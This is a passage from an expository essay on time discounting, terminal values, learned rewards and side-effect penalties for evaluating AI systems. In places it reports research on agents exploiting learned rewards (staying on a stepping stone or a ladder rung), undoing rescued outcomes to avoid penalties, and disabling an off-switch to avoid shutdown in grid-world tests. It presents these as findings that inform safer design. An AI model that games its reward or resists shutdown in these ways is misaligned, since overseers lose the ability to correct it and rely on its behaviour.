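A developer could avoid the difficulty by imposing one discount factor γ on everybody, but this would override some people's preferences about time. Klassen and colleagues find a similar need for memory for a different reason, pointing out that an assistant that satisfies different friends at different dinners has to remember whose turn it is.

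### Terminal values

A score with a cut-off doesn't have to ignore what comes later. It can add a terminal value, an estimate of everything after the cut-off:

score = discounted rewards in the first T steps + γ^T × V(state after step T)

If V is right, the choice of T doesn't change the score. At γ = 0.9, the student's five bad weeks are worth −0.41 at the start of the second week. An evaluator who stops after one week and adds this estimate gets 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.41, or −0.07, the same as after six weeks. But the verdict now depends mostly on the estimate. If the evaluator guesses −0.3 instead, the score becomes +0.03 and the assistant passes. Waiting longer before adding the estimate reduces the effect of such errors, because γ^T shrinks.

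Human judges may add a terminal value without being asked. AI developers often show people two short fragments of behaviour, ask which is better, and infer a reward function from the answers. The usual method assumes that people compare the total reward within each fragment. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that people also consider what will probably happen next. Someone comparing two fragments of a chess game looks at who is likely to win from the position where each fragment ends, even though neither fragment contains a win.

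Marklund and Van Roy compare three accounts of such choices. The first counts only the rewards in the fragment. The second counts how much worse each action was than the best one available, which gives the right reward only if the judge understands the environment correctly. The third, which they favour, counts the fragment's rewards plus the future rewards the judge expects, rightly or wrongly, from the fragment's last state. They prove that under certain assumptions a learner using the third account can separate what people want from what they believe.

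The test used two simulated judges on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same goal from both judges using three-step fragments, with an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. It learned faster when both fragments in a comparison ended in the same square, because the expected futures then cancel out.

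The simulated judges followed the theory exactly, so the test doesn't show that real people do. The proof also assumes that judges expect a fragment's influence on the future to wear off, which excludes the permanent harms that make the time horizon important.

If the third account is roughly right, a student who gives a thumbs-up after one reply may be rating both the relief and the weeks they expect to follow, and may be wrong about those weeks. Later losses can also be counted twice. Suppose a far-sighted judge rates the first week at −0.2, having already subtracted the 0.5 that the student will lose later. An evaluator who takes this as the first week's reward and then adds the five later losses gets −0.7 instead of −0.2.

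### When a forecast becomes a reward

The consequences are worse when a system trains on such a judgment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with three states: an ordinary state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually has to wait a long time for another chance.

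Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1 in 100 per step. An agent that always tries to move on earns about 0.19 per step on average. Now suppose judges approve of the stepping stone because it leads to the goal, and the learned reward gives it +1 instead of −1. An agent trained on that reward earns 1 per step by staying on the stepping stone, but only about 0.21 by moving on. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

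This outcome requires that the agent can't visit the rewarding state often and can easily remain in a state that is promising but unpleasant or useless in itself. Marklund and colleagues also prove that the usual learning method can create the error. If judges compare single steps and take the future into account, the method learns their forecast as though it were the reward. If they compare longer fragments, it learns a mixture of the forecast and the reward.

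The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, but something similar has happened in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the system earns reward for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, it earns the most reward by never asking patients to resist for more than a minute.

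The same could happen to an assistant that earns approval for asking the student good questions. The judges approve because questions help the student reach a view, but the assistant may learn to keep asking. A partial remedy is to reward improvements in the student's prospects instead of the prospects, so that repeating earlier questions earns nothing. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to add such rewards without changing which policy is best.

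## Whether later changes should count for less

Most of the reasons for discounting in reinforcement learning are practical, such as keeping totals finite or making learning faster. Whether an effect should count for less just because it comes later is a moral question. Economists and philosophers have argued about it for a century, mostly when discussing how much people alive now should give up for later generations. They usually express discounting as a yearly rate. A rate of 2% multiplies an effect's weight by about 0.98 for each year of delay, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.98 per year.

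### The Ramsey rule

Ramsey (1928) asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* how much of its income a nation should save, and economists' standard formula for the discount rate developed from his answer. In the usual model, which Greaves sets out in *Discounting for climate change*, people's well-being depends on their consumption, roughly the goods and services they use. The value of a future is the sum of everyone's well-being at every date, weighted by date.

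Suppose society can give up k pounds of consumption now to gain one pound in t years. The trade breaks even when the well-being lost now equals the weighted well-being gained later:

k × (well-being from an extra pound now) = e^(−δt) × (well-being from an extra pound in year t)

Here δ is the rate at which the weight on well-being itself falls. People who already have a lot get less from an extra pound. If consumption grows at a rate g, and each 1% rise in consumption makes an extra pound worth η% less, then the well-being from an extra pound falls at a rate of ηg a year. So k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t), and the discount rate on consumption is

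r = δ + ηg.

An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2.

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed a 2007 review of the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern. Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, used δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which gives 5%. Damage of £1 million in a hundred years is worth preventing at a cost of about £247,000 today on Stern's figures, but only £6,700 on Nordhaus's. Stern called for immediate and widespread cuts in emissions, and Nordhaus for a gradual increase in effort. According to Greaves, the discount rate explains almost all of that difference. The growth term, ηg, accounts for 2.7 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates and δ for only 0.9, although people often describe the dispute as being about whether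 future people matter as much as we do.

### Which reasons apply to values

The growth term is a reason to discount money, but not a score of how well values are served. The student's −0.1 a week is such a score, so it corresponds to well-being in the model rather than to consumption. If the student were richer and money therefore mattered less, the weekly figures would already reflect that, so discounting them for growth would count that effect twice.

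Prioritarianism could bring back something like the growth term. It holds that a gain in well-being matters less when it goes to someone whose life is already going well, so later changes would count for less if people's values were better served over time. But the student's situation gets worse after the first week, so the later losses would count for more. Rising incomes alone give no general reason to expect people's values to be better served every year.

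Some valuable things don't grow with the economy. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed economists and found that those who mentioned environmental scarcity recommended discount rates almost one percentage point lower. The reasoning is that if televisions become plentiful and forests don't, a forest becomes more valuable relative to a television. Economic growth probably doesn't make close friendship or independent judgement more plentiful either, so their relative value would also rise.

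The growth term has even less to do with the values people hold. If an assistant leaves a generation indifferent to privacy, that generation's wealth doesn't make the change any smaller.

Discounting for the chance that there will be no future to affect does carry over to changes in values. Stern thought that an effect shouldn't count for less just because it comes later, and set δ at 0.1% a year only to allow for the risk that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate change. That risk comes to almost 10% over a century. If nobody is alive, nobody holds values and there are none to serve, so the risk reduces the expected size of both kinds of effect. For the student's six weeks, the reduction is about 0.01%, which an evaluator can ignore. For a permanent change in a whole society, the 0.1% rate gives an effective horizon of 1,000 years.

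A fixed rate doesn't account for an action that raises the risk itself, as reckless driving does. Published values of δ also often combine the risk with a preference for earlier well-being. According to *Declining Discount Rates*, by Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, the British government's δ of 1.5% included both. A developer who borrowed that number wouldn't know how much of it was a forecast and how much was a moral judgement.

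### The case against pure time preference

The part of δ that does not reflect extinction risk is pure time preference. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination". The philosopher Derek Parfit likewise held that remoteness in time has no moral significance in itself. It is hard to see why curing the same person's headache should be worth less in one year than in another. The consequences over long periods are also hard to accept. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, one harm today counts as much as 148 equal harms 500 years from now.

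Ramsey may have felt differently in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discuss an earlier after-dinner talk in which he seemed less concerned about the far future. One explanation they report is that the talk expressed a personal discount rate and the article a public one, and a person can consistently have both.

Greaves describes two further arguments. One, from the economist Tyler Cowen, uses the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose Sarah could live in this century with a lifetime well-being of 50 or in the next with 51, and nobody else is affected. By the Pareto principle, the later life is better. But a pure time preference of 1% a year reduces the 51 to about 19 over a hundred years, so the earlier life scores higher,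 although it is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else.

The other argument concerns the past. If δ is positive for past dates as well as future ones, the weights rise the further back we look, so a death in 1800 was worse than a death now, which is absurd. If we discount only the future, we can foresee that we'll regret our choices. Greaves imagines Ben, who cuts the weight of his future enjoyment by 60% for each day of delay but doesn't discount the past. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday (0.4) to two on Wednesday (2 × 0.16 = 0.32). By Wednesday he thinks two would have been better, as he could have predicted on Monday. Greaves considers such regret less serious than a plan the person will later try to reverse, but it would still be awkward for an auditor. At γ = 0.75 a week, the assistant's verdict scores +0.07 in advance, but the same facts give −0.2 when an auditor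 looks back after six weeks without discounting.

### The case for it

Nordhaus argued that economists can observe the discount rate in markets, and cited returns on investment of around 6%. If the true rate were even 4%, Stern's growth figure would require either a δ of 2.7% or an η of 3. One argument for using the market rate is about opportunity cost. If money invested elsewhere would earn 6%, later generations would be better off with the proceeds than with a climate project that returns 2%. Greaves replies that this is a reason to prefer one investment to another, whereas the Ramsey rule is for deciding whether to invest or to consume now. The argument also depends on a market, and an assistant can't invest the student's relief from the first week and return it with interest in the sixth.

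The other argument is that democratic governments should respect the trade-offs people make. Nordhaus accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" by imposing a planner's ethics on the public. But saving behaviour mostly shows how people treat their own futures, and being careless about their own old age doesn't give them the right to be careless about other people's. Future generations also have no say in today's interest rates. Whether that matters depends on what a government is for. The economist Stephen Marglin thought a government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, while Arthur Pigou saw it as a trustee for the unborn as well. Stern's defenders add that a published review contributes to democratic debate rather than replacing it. A developer who infers a discount factor from users' ratings has the same problem, because the ratings come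 only from people in the conversation, and only during it.

A more philosophical defence appeals to partiality. Most people think they may put their own children before strangers, and the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that we may favour nearer generations in the same way. Cowen and Parfit answered that permission to favour one's family doesn't make strangers' well-being less valuable. Partiality also depends more on relationships than on dates, since a grandchild and a stranger born on the same day are equally distant in time. One philosopher surveyed for *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) suggested that partiality supports a rate that falls to zero within a few generations. That seems about right, and it doesn't support a constant rate. The case for discounting the student's sixth week is weaker still,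 since the student is no more of a stranger by then.

The argument that has most force is that a zero rate can demand too much of people living now. Ramsey's own calculation shows the problem. Ramsey assumed that there is a highest attainable level of enjoyment, "bliss", and that a nation should save until it gets there. Spending an extra pound today delays bliss slightly. The best plan therefore balances the two, so that

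saving × (enjoyment from an extra pound) = bliss − present enjoyment.

In Ramsey's example, a family has £500 a year, and bliss is 8 on a scale of enjoyment. If the family spends £200, its enjoyment is 3 and an extra pound adds about 1/60. Its enjoyment is 5 short of bliss, and 5 divided by 1/60 is 300, so the family should save £300 of its £500. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow later calculated that under plausible conditions a zero discount rate would require people to save over two thirds of their income to benefit descendants who would be richer than they are.

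One reply is to raise η instead of δ. Suppose income comes only from capital, which earns a constant return r. With δ = 0, the Ramsey rule becomes r = ηg. Capital has to grow at the same rate g as consumption, which requires saving a share g/r of income, or 1/η. The best saving rate is then two thirds at η = 1.5 and one third at η = 3. Someone who finds two thirds excessive can conclude that extra consumption does less good for the rich than Arrow assumed, and still give all generations equal weight.

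This reply doesn't directly apply to a score of values served, because the score doesn't include consumption and so has no η to raise. With no discounting and a long enough future, a tiny permanent gain could outweigh heavy losses now, as it does under Blackwell optimality. But pure time preference is a clumsy remedy, because it also gives less weight to serious harms that come late. A limit on how badly anyone's values may be served at any time, like the penalty in the water-delivery experiment, addresses the excessive sacrifice directly.

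### Equal treatment of infinitely many generations

A score with no cut-off and no discounting also has a mathematical problem. Consider an endless sequence of generations, each with a number for how well its values are served. Two conditions on the score look reasonable. Anonymity requires that the score stay the same if we swap the numbers of any two generations. Strong Pareto requires that the score rise if at least one generation does better and none does worse.

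In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that no continuous score can meet both conditions, where "continuous" means that tiny changes in the numbers never make the score jump. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score, continuous or not, can meet both. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reviews Diamond's result and its successors.

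Their proof works even if each generation can only do badly (0) or well (1). We assign each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, using up all the fractions. For any number x between 0 and 1, we consider a future in which the generations with fractions below x do well and the rest do badly. If one more generation does well, strong Pareto requires the score to rise, so the old and new scores form the ends of an interval for x. For any larger number y, infinitely many more generations do well. By anonymity we can swap the extra generation with one of those, which shows that the whole interval for x lies below the interval for y. Every number between 0 and 1 would therefore need a separate interval containing at least one fraction, which is impossible because there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

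Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a ranking without scores can still meet both conditions. But nobody can write down an explicit rule for such a ranking, as William Zame showed in 2007, so an auditor couldn't use one.

The remaining possibility is to weaken one of the conditions. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) points out that a score which gives every future the same number satisfies anonymity. The long-run average is a less trivial example, but it ignores what happens to any finite number of generations. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) use a weaker condition, under which the score must rise whenever no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. They prove that an anonymous score meeting this condition exists exactly when the possible levels contain no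 subset ordered like the integers (..., −1, 0, 1, ...). Such a score therefore exists for a scale from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but not for one that allows every value in between.

The score they construct for levels 1, 2, 3 and so on shows a drawback that such a solution can have. The future with fewer generations at the lowest level ranks higher, and the next level is compared only if two futures tie. A future with one generation at level 1 and all the others at level 100 therefore ranks below a future in which everyone is at level 2 for ever.

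In *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026) let levels take any value from 0 to 1. Their score is anonymous, never falls when someone gains, and ranks one future below another if its first generation is worse off and everyone else is at the same constant level in both. But the score jumps at every fraction, so a tiny measurement error could decide the result. For example, when everybody's level rises from just under 0.5 to 0.5, the score rises by at least 65% of the difference between the scores for everyone being at 0 for ever and everyone being at 1 for ever.

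The impossibility results are a weak reason for positive pure time preference, though many economists have taken them as one. Partha Dasgupta has pointed out that any positive rate, however small, avoids the problem, so the theorems are no reason to prefer 1% to a rate too small to matter in practice. A constant risk of extinction also makes the expected total finite, without treating anyone's well-being as less important because of its date.

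### When the right rate is uncertain

People who can't agree on a discount rate might average the candidates, and the method of averaging matters a great deal. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued for averaging the weights that the rates produce, not the rates themselves. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever. The equivalent rate is the single constant rate that would give the average of the two weights.

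| Delay (years) | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 3.96% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.56% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.69% |
| 400 | 0.018 | almost 0 | 0.009 | 1.17% |

The equivalent rate starts near the average of 4% and falls towards 1% over time. At 7%, an effect a century away has almost no weight, so nearly all of the average weight comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%. A constant 4% would give an effect in a hundred years a weight of 0.018, a tenth of the figure in the table. The same arithmetic applies to a group whose members have different discount factors.

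The decline depends on the uncertainty persisting. If a new coin toss each year chose between 1% and 7%, high and low rates would tend to cancel out and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.96%. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how persistent changes are. The British government based the declining schedule it adopted in 2003 on their work. Under that schedule, the equivalent rate falls from 3.5% to 2% over 300 years. A French schedule from 2005 goes from 4% to 2.2%.

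Christian Gollier found a puzzle in Weitzman's argument. We can ask what a pound invested today will be worth in a hundred years, instead of what a future pound is worth today. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is about £550, equivalent to a rate of 6.3%. This equivalent rate rises towards 7% over longer periods, the opposite of Weitzman's result. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct once we calculate expected well-being directly, but continuing disagreement about why and under what conditions.

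Most of this concerns interest rates, which a score of values doesn't need. But Weitzman's arithmetic applies without any puzzle when the uncertainty is about whether an effect will last. Suppose an evaluator thinks the weekly chance that the student's decision stops having effects is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that it still has effects after a hundred weeks is the average of the chances under the two rates, about 18%. An evaluator who used the average weekly rate of 4% instead would get about 2% and badly underestimate the late effects.

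Averaging over moral views in the same way is more doubtful. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, Weitzman showed that even a tiny probability that the right pure time preference is close to zero can make the expected discounted harm from climate change approach infinity. Averaging moral views this way therefore lets the most patient view determine all our judgments about the far future, however few people hold it.

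Greaves notes that discount rates that decline for Weitzman's reason can lead people to reverse their plans, as can the other non-geometric weights that Strotz studied. Ramsey had already seen this problem in 1928. He pointed out that if we used a higher rate for the first fifty years, we would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one.

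### What experts recommend

Weitzman asked over 2,000 economists what discount rate to use for climate policy and got answers from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%. The question didn't separate pure time preference from growth, so the answers didn't show what the respondents disagreed about. In 2014, Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting and asked about the components separately. Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in 2016 and 2017.

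| | Economists (Drupp and colleagues) | Philosophers (Nesje and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts identified | 627 | 46 |
| Replied | 197 | 29 |
| Gave any numbers | 185 | 15 |
| Median discount rate | 2% | 2.4% |
| Median δ | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Median η | 1 | 1.25 |

The two groups agree closely on the overall rate, and over three quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable. Nesje and colleagues put each group's median values of δ and η into a climate model, which estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 at $219 and $227. But the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the philosophers' lower δ reduces their rate while their higher η raises it. A score of values served doesn't use η, so the agreement on 2% doesn't apply to it, but the disagreement about δ does.

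Even among the economists, the most common answer for δ was zero, and 38% gave a figure between zero and 0.1%. The mean was 1.1% because a minority gave much higher figures. Most didn't follow the Ramsey rule when recommending an overall rate. Their figures for its components implied 3.5% on average, but they recommended 2.3%, and many mentioned uncertainty or environmental scarcity as reasons for a lower rate. *The discounting premium puzzle*, another survey of economists, found that three quarters wanted different rates for projects with different risks. Those who preferred a single rate disagreed about what to base it on.

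The philosophers' figures are not very reliable. Only 14 of them gave a value for δ, and about half of those who replied gave no numbers, often because they objected to reducing the question to a formula. The economists' sample is much larger, but publishing on discounting doesn't make someone an authority on what we owe to future people.

Still, the surveys put a rough limit on what pure time preference can justify. The highest δ that any economist recommended was 8% a year, or a γ of about 0.998 a week. At that rate the student's six-week score is still −0.20 after rounding. A γ of 0.75 a week, which would make the score positive, implies a yearly rate of about 1,500%. The survey questions were about public projects that affect several generations, and a student may be far more impatient about the next month of their own life. But a developer who sets γ at 0.75 a week can't defend it as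 the ordinary social discount rate.

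## Delayed and irreversible effects

A discount rate sets how much a late harm counts, but someone must first attribute the harm to an action. Research on impact measures covers this attribution in detail. An impact measure penalizes an AI system for changing the world in ways its task doesn't require. The designer subtracts the penalty from the task reward. With a suitable weight on the penalty, a robot will still break eggs to make an omelette, but it will walk around a vase instead of knocking it over.

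*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides a side-effect penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. The baseline determines which delayed effects count against which action, and the deviation measure determines how much more heavily a permanent change is penalized than a temporary one.

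### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent's actions change anything, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other changes. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt first.

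The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. If a customer is about to eat some sushi, he would have eaten it without the agent too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can make the agent undo the good it has done, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a vase will fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is penalized as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

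Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* to prevent this. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

### Delayed harm and inaction rollouts

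The stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had not acted. When the vase breaks, it has been on the belt since before the agent's latest action, so it breaks in the baseline too, and no comparison registers the breakage. Similarly, the assistant's verdict would earn +0.3 for the student's first week, and the five later losses would not count against any action.

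The remedy is to compare inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent takes no further action. One rollout starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline state. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later step. In their tests, which lasted at most 20 steps, the rollouts ran to the ninth. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the whole rollout with discounting:

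rollout value = (1−γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here V₀, V₁ and so on measure what the agent could still reach or achieve at each step of the rollout, and the factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1. If a vase breaking after k steps permanently lowers V by 1, the two rollout values differ by γ^k.

| Vase breaks after | Difference at step 9 only | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 |
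|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 9 steps | 1 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 10 steps | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 steps | 0 | almost 0 | 0.37 |

Comparing at one step is simple, but it ignores any effects after that step and any harm that begins and ends before it. The discounted sum counts every step, but at γ = 0.9 a vase that breaks after 100 steps adds almost nothing to the total. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that the window must be long enough to include an action's delayed effects. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events. That is easy to arrange in a 20-step game, but the designer of a chatbot doesn't know when the relevant events will happen.

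Turner and colleagues also show that a discount factor close to 1 doesn't make up for a missing rollout. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The penalty is the total change in how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1−γ). Doing nothing for one step is worth γ/(1−γ), which is almost as much, because the calculation assumes that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards, and it can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore

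1/(1−γ) − γ/(1−γ) = 1.

A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. The shortfall grows as γ approaches 1. Rollouts compare a future in which the agent is still running with one in which it has shut down, so the penalty is large. In the experiments, the agent with nine-step rollouts left the switch alone. The agent without rollouts disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was so high that the agent never finished any task.

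Turner and colleagues also varied γ for the agent without rollouts. In a task where the agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out, the best value was about 0.996. At low values, the auxiliary goals depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that it received a substantial penalty just for moving. As γ approached 1, performance fell because the agent needed more data to learn how well it could pursue each goal. The best value therefore depends partly on how much data the agent needs. It doesn't show how far ahead side effects matter, since a γ of 0.996 has an effective horizon of 250 steps and these episodes ended after 20.

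### Harm in small steps

Rollouts don't solve the problem of slow drift. Suppose every reply from an assistant permanently worsens the fit between a user's situation and their values by 0.01, and an auditor rejects any reply with an impact above 0.05. Each reply has a stepwise impact of 0.01, and its rollout impact is also 0.01 because the change is permanent and the weights add up to 1. After 100 replies, every reply has passed, but the total harm is 1.00, twenty times the limit. With the inaction baseline, the accumulated deviation would exceed the limit at the sixth reply.

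A penalty with no limit, like those Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues use, works somewhat better because it applies to every step. But the system will still keep going as long as each reply earns slightly more than its small penalty. Discounting also makes the total penalty look smaller in advance. At γ = 0.9, all 100 penalties add up to 0.10 when the system makes its first reply.

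An auditor could check each reply against the stepwise baseline and the accumulated change against a fixed date. A fixed date gives a system in training an incentive to interfere or offset, but the risk is much smaller if the auditor never trains the system on the result. It is harder to estimate how the user would have fared over 100 conversations that didn't take place.

### Reachability and the time it takes to recover

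To measure how hard a change is to undo, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. The discount factor γ_r applies to recovery time and needn't equal the γ that weights later effects. If the agent can never get back, N is infinite and R is 0 for any γ_r below 1. If γ_r is exactly 1, R is the best available chance of ever getting back. The simplest penalty is 1 − R, where y is the baseline state.

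| Time needed to get back | Penalty at γ_r = 1 | Penalty at γ_r = 0.99 | Penalty at γ_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 0.63 | almost 1 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ_r = 1, only irreversible changes are penalized, so a harm that takes a century to repair carries no penalty. Below 1, slow recovery is penalized too. At 0.9, the penalty for damage that takes 100 steps to repair is practically the same as for permanent damage. Lowering γ_r therefore increases the penalty for slow repairs, whereas lowering γ reduces the weight of late harms in the score. A developer who uses one number for both will be strict about slow repairs and lenient about late harms, probably without intending either.

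The penalty 1 − R has another weakness, which is that it can't exceed 1. Once an agent has broken one vase, it can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability corrects this by considering every possible state s:

penalty = average over all s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

If an agent is penalised for making states unreachable, the penalty grows as it breaks more vases, because more states are then out of reach. Attainable utility preservation instead measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of goals, and it penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

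Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds, training each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaging over 20 runs. The table gives the results for relative reachability at γ_r = 0.99. In the box test, the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where the box would be stuck.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails: removes the dish | Passes | Passes |
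| Inaction | Passes | Fails: puts the vase back | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The simpler penalty 1 − R failed the box test with every baseline, because moving the box at all is irreversible and so both routes received the maximum penalty. With the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses alone, setting γ_r = 1 stopped the agent from putting the vase back on the belt. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for the rescue and had none to offset by putting the vase back.

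In another test, agents with the inaction baseline disabled an off-switch if they were penalised only for losses of ability, because staying on counts as a gain. Penalising gains too prevented this, but it can also discourage useful improvements. Turner and colleagues' full method, using 30 randomly generated goals, passed all five of their own tests. The version of relative reachability they compared it with failed two. They attribute those failures to its baseline and to its ignoring gains.

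These results are a proof of concept. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if the agents did nothing, and calculating reachability between every pair of states is impractical outside a small grid. The vase test also ended after 20 steps, so it provides little evidence about harms that arrive much later.

### Problems with inaction as a standard

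Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that doing nothing isn't always safe. If a self-driving car does nothing on a motorway, it will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that, because inaction at any moment on a winding road leads to a crash, the car receives no penalty for spilling the passengers' coffee, which would have spilled in the crash anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021, which is to compare the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. For the student's assistant, letting the student decide is a more sensible baseline than silence.

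Assuming inaction inside the rollout causes a related problem. An agent that jumps and then does nothing can't prepare to land, so the rollout makes every jump look dangerous. Similarly, an assistant that wants to help the student with a series of questions would have to justify the first as though it would never ask the second. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. This seems right for an auditor testing a finished system, but during training the penalty would depend on behaviour that is still changing.

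Offsetting an action's effects is sometimes good. Suppose a robot leaves the house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the robot leaves the door open. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. If the penalty covers every change, closing the door even adds to it, because it alters what would otherwise happen. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise, in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over that period. This gives the agent a reason to undo its own side effects within the period. Undoing something from long ago is more dangerous, since other people may have made decisions that rely on it. If a student has already apologised to a friend because of an assistant's advice, withdrawing the advice won't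 restore the earlier situation.

The most serious objection is that impact isn't the same as harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. No weight on the penalty fixes this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the toxic process. Penalizing irreversibility has the same limitation, because many good things are irreversible. For example, a vaccine that eradicates a disease makes many states of the world unreachable.

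The penalty weight is hard to choose because a designer who lowers it gradually may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the weight while the system operates, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

Recent methods for evaluating AI agents use simpler versions of these ideas. *Ajar* (2026) tests defences that restrict what an agent may do and weights each forbidden action by whether someone can undo it and how far its effects reach, so an unauthorised transfer of funds counts for more than a look at a calendar. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by reversibility, scope and the access they give to others. Its top grade requires a sequence of at least two consequential actions, each more severe than the one before. A hundred equally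 small harms would never receive that grade, so this grading also misses slow drift. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) replaces γ_r with a deadline. An action has a side effect if it changes something outside the agent, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely undo the change within time and cost limits set by contract. A deadline is easier to defend than a discount factor when the change is to a database or a bank balance, because people know roughly how long they can wait for a refund.

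### Option value

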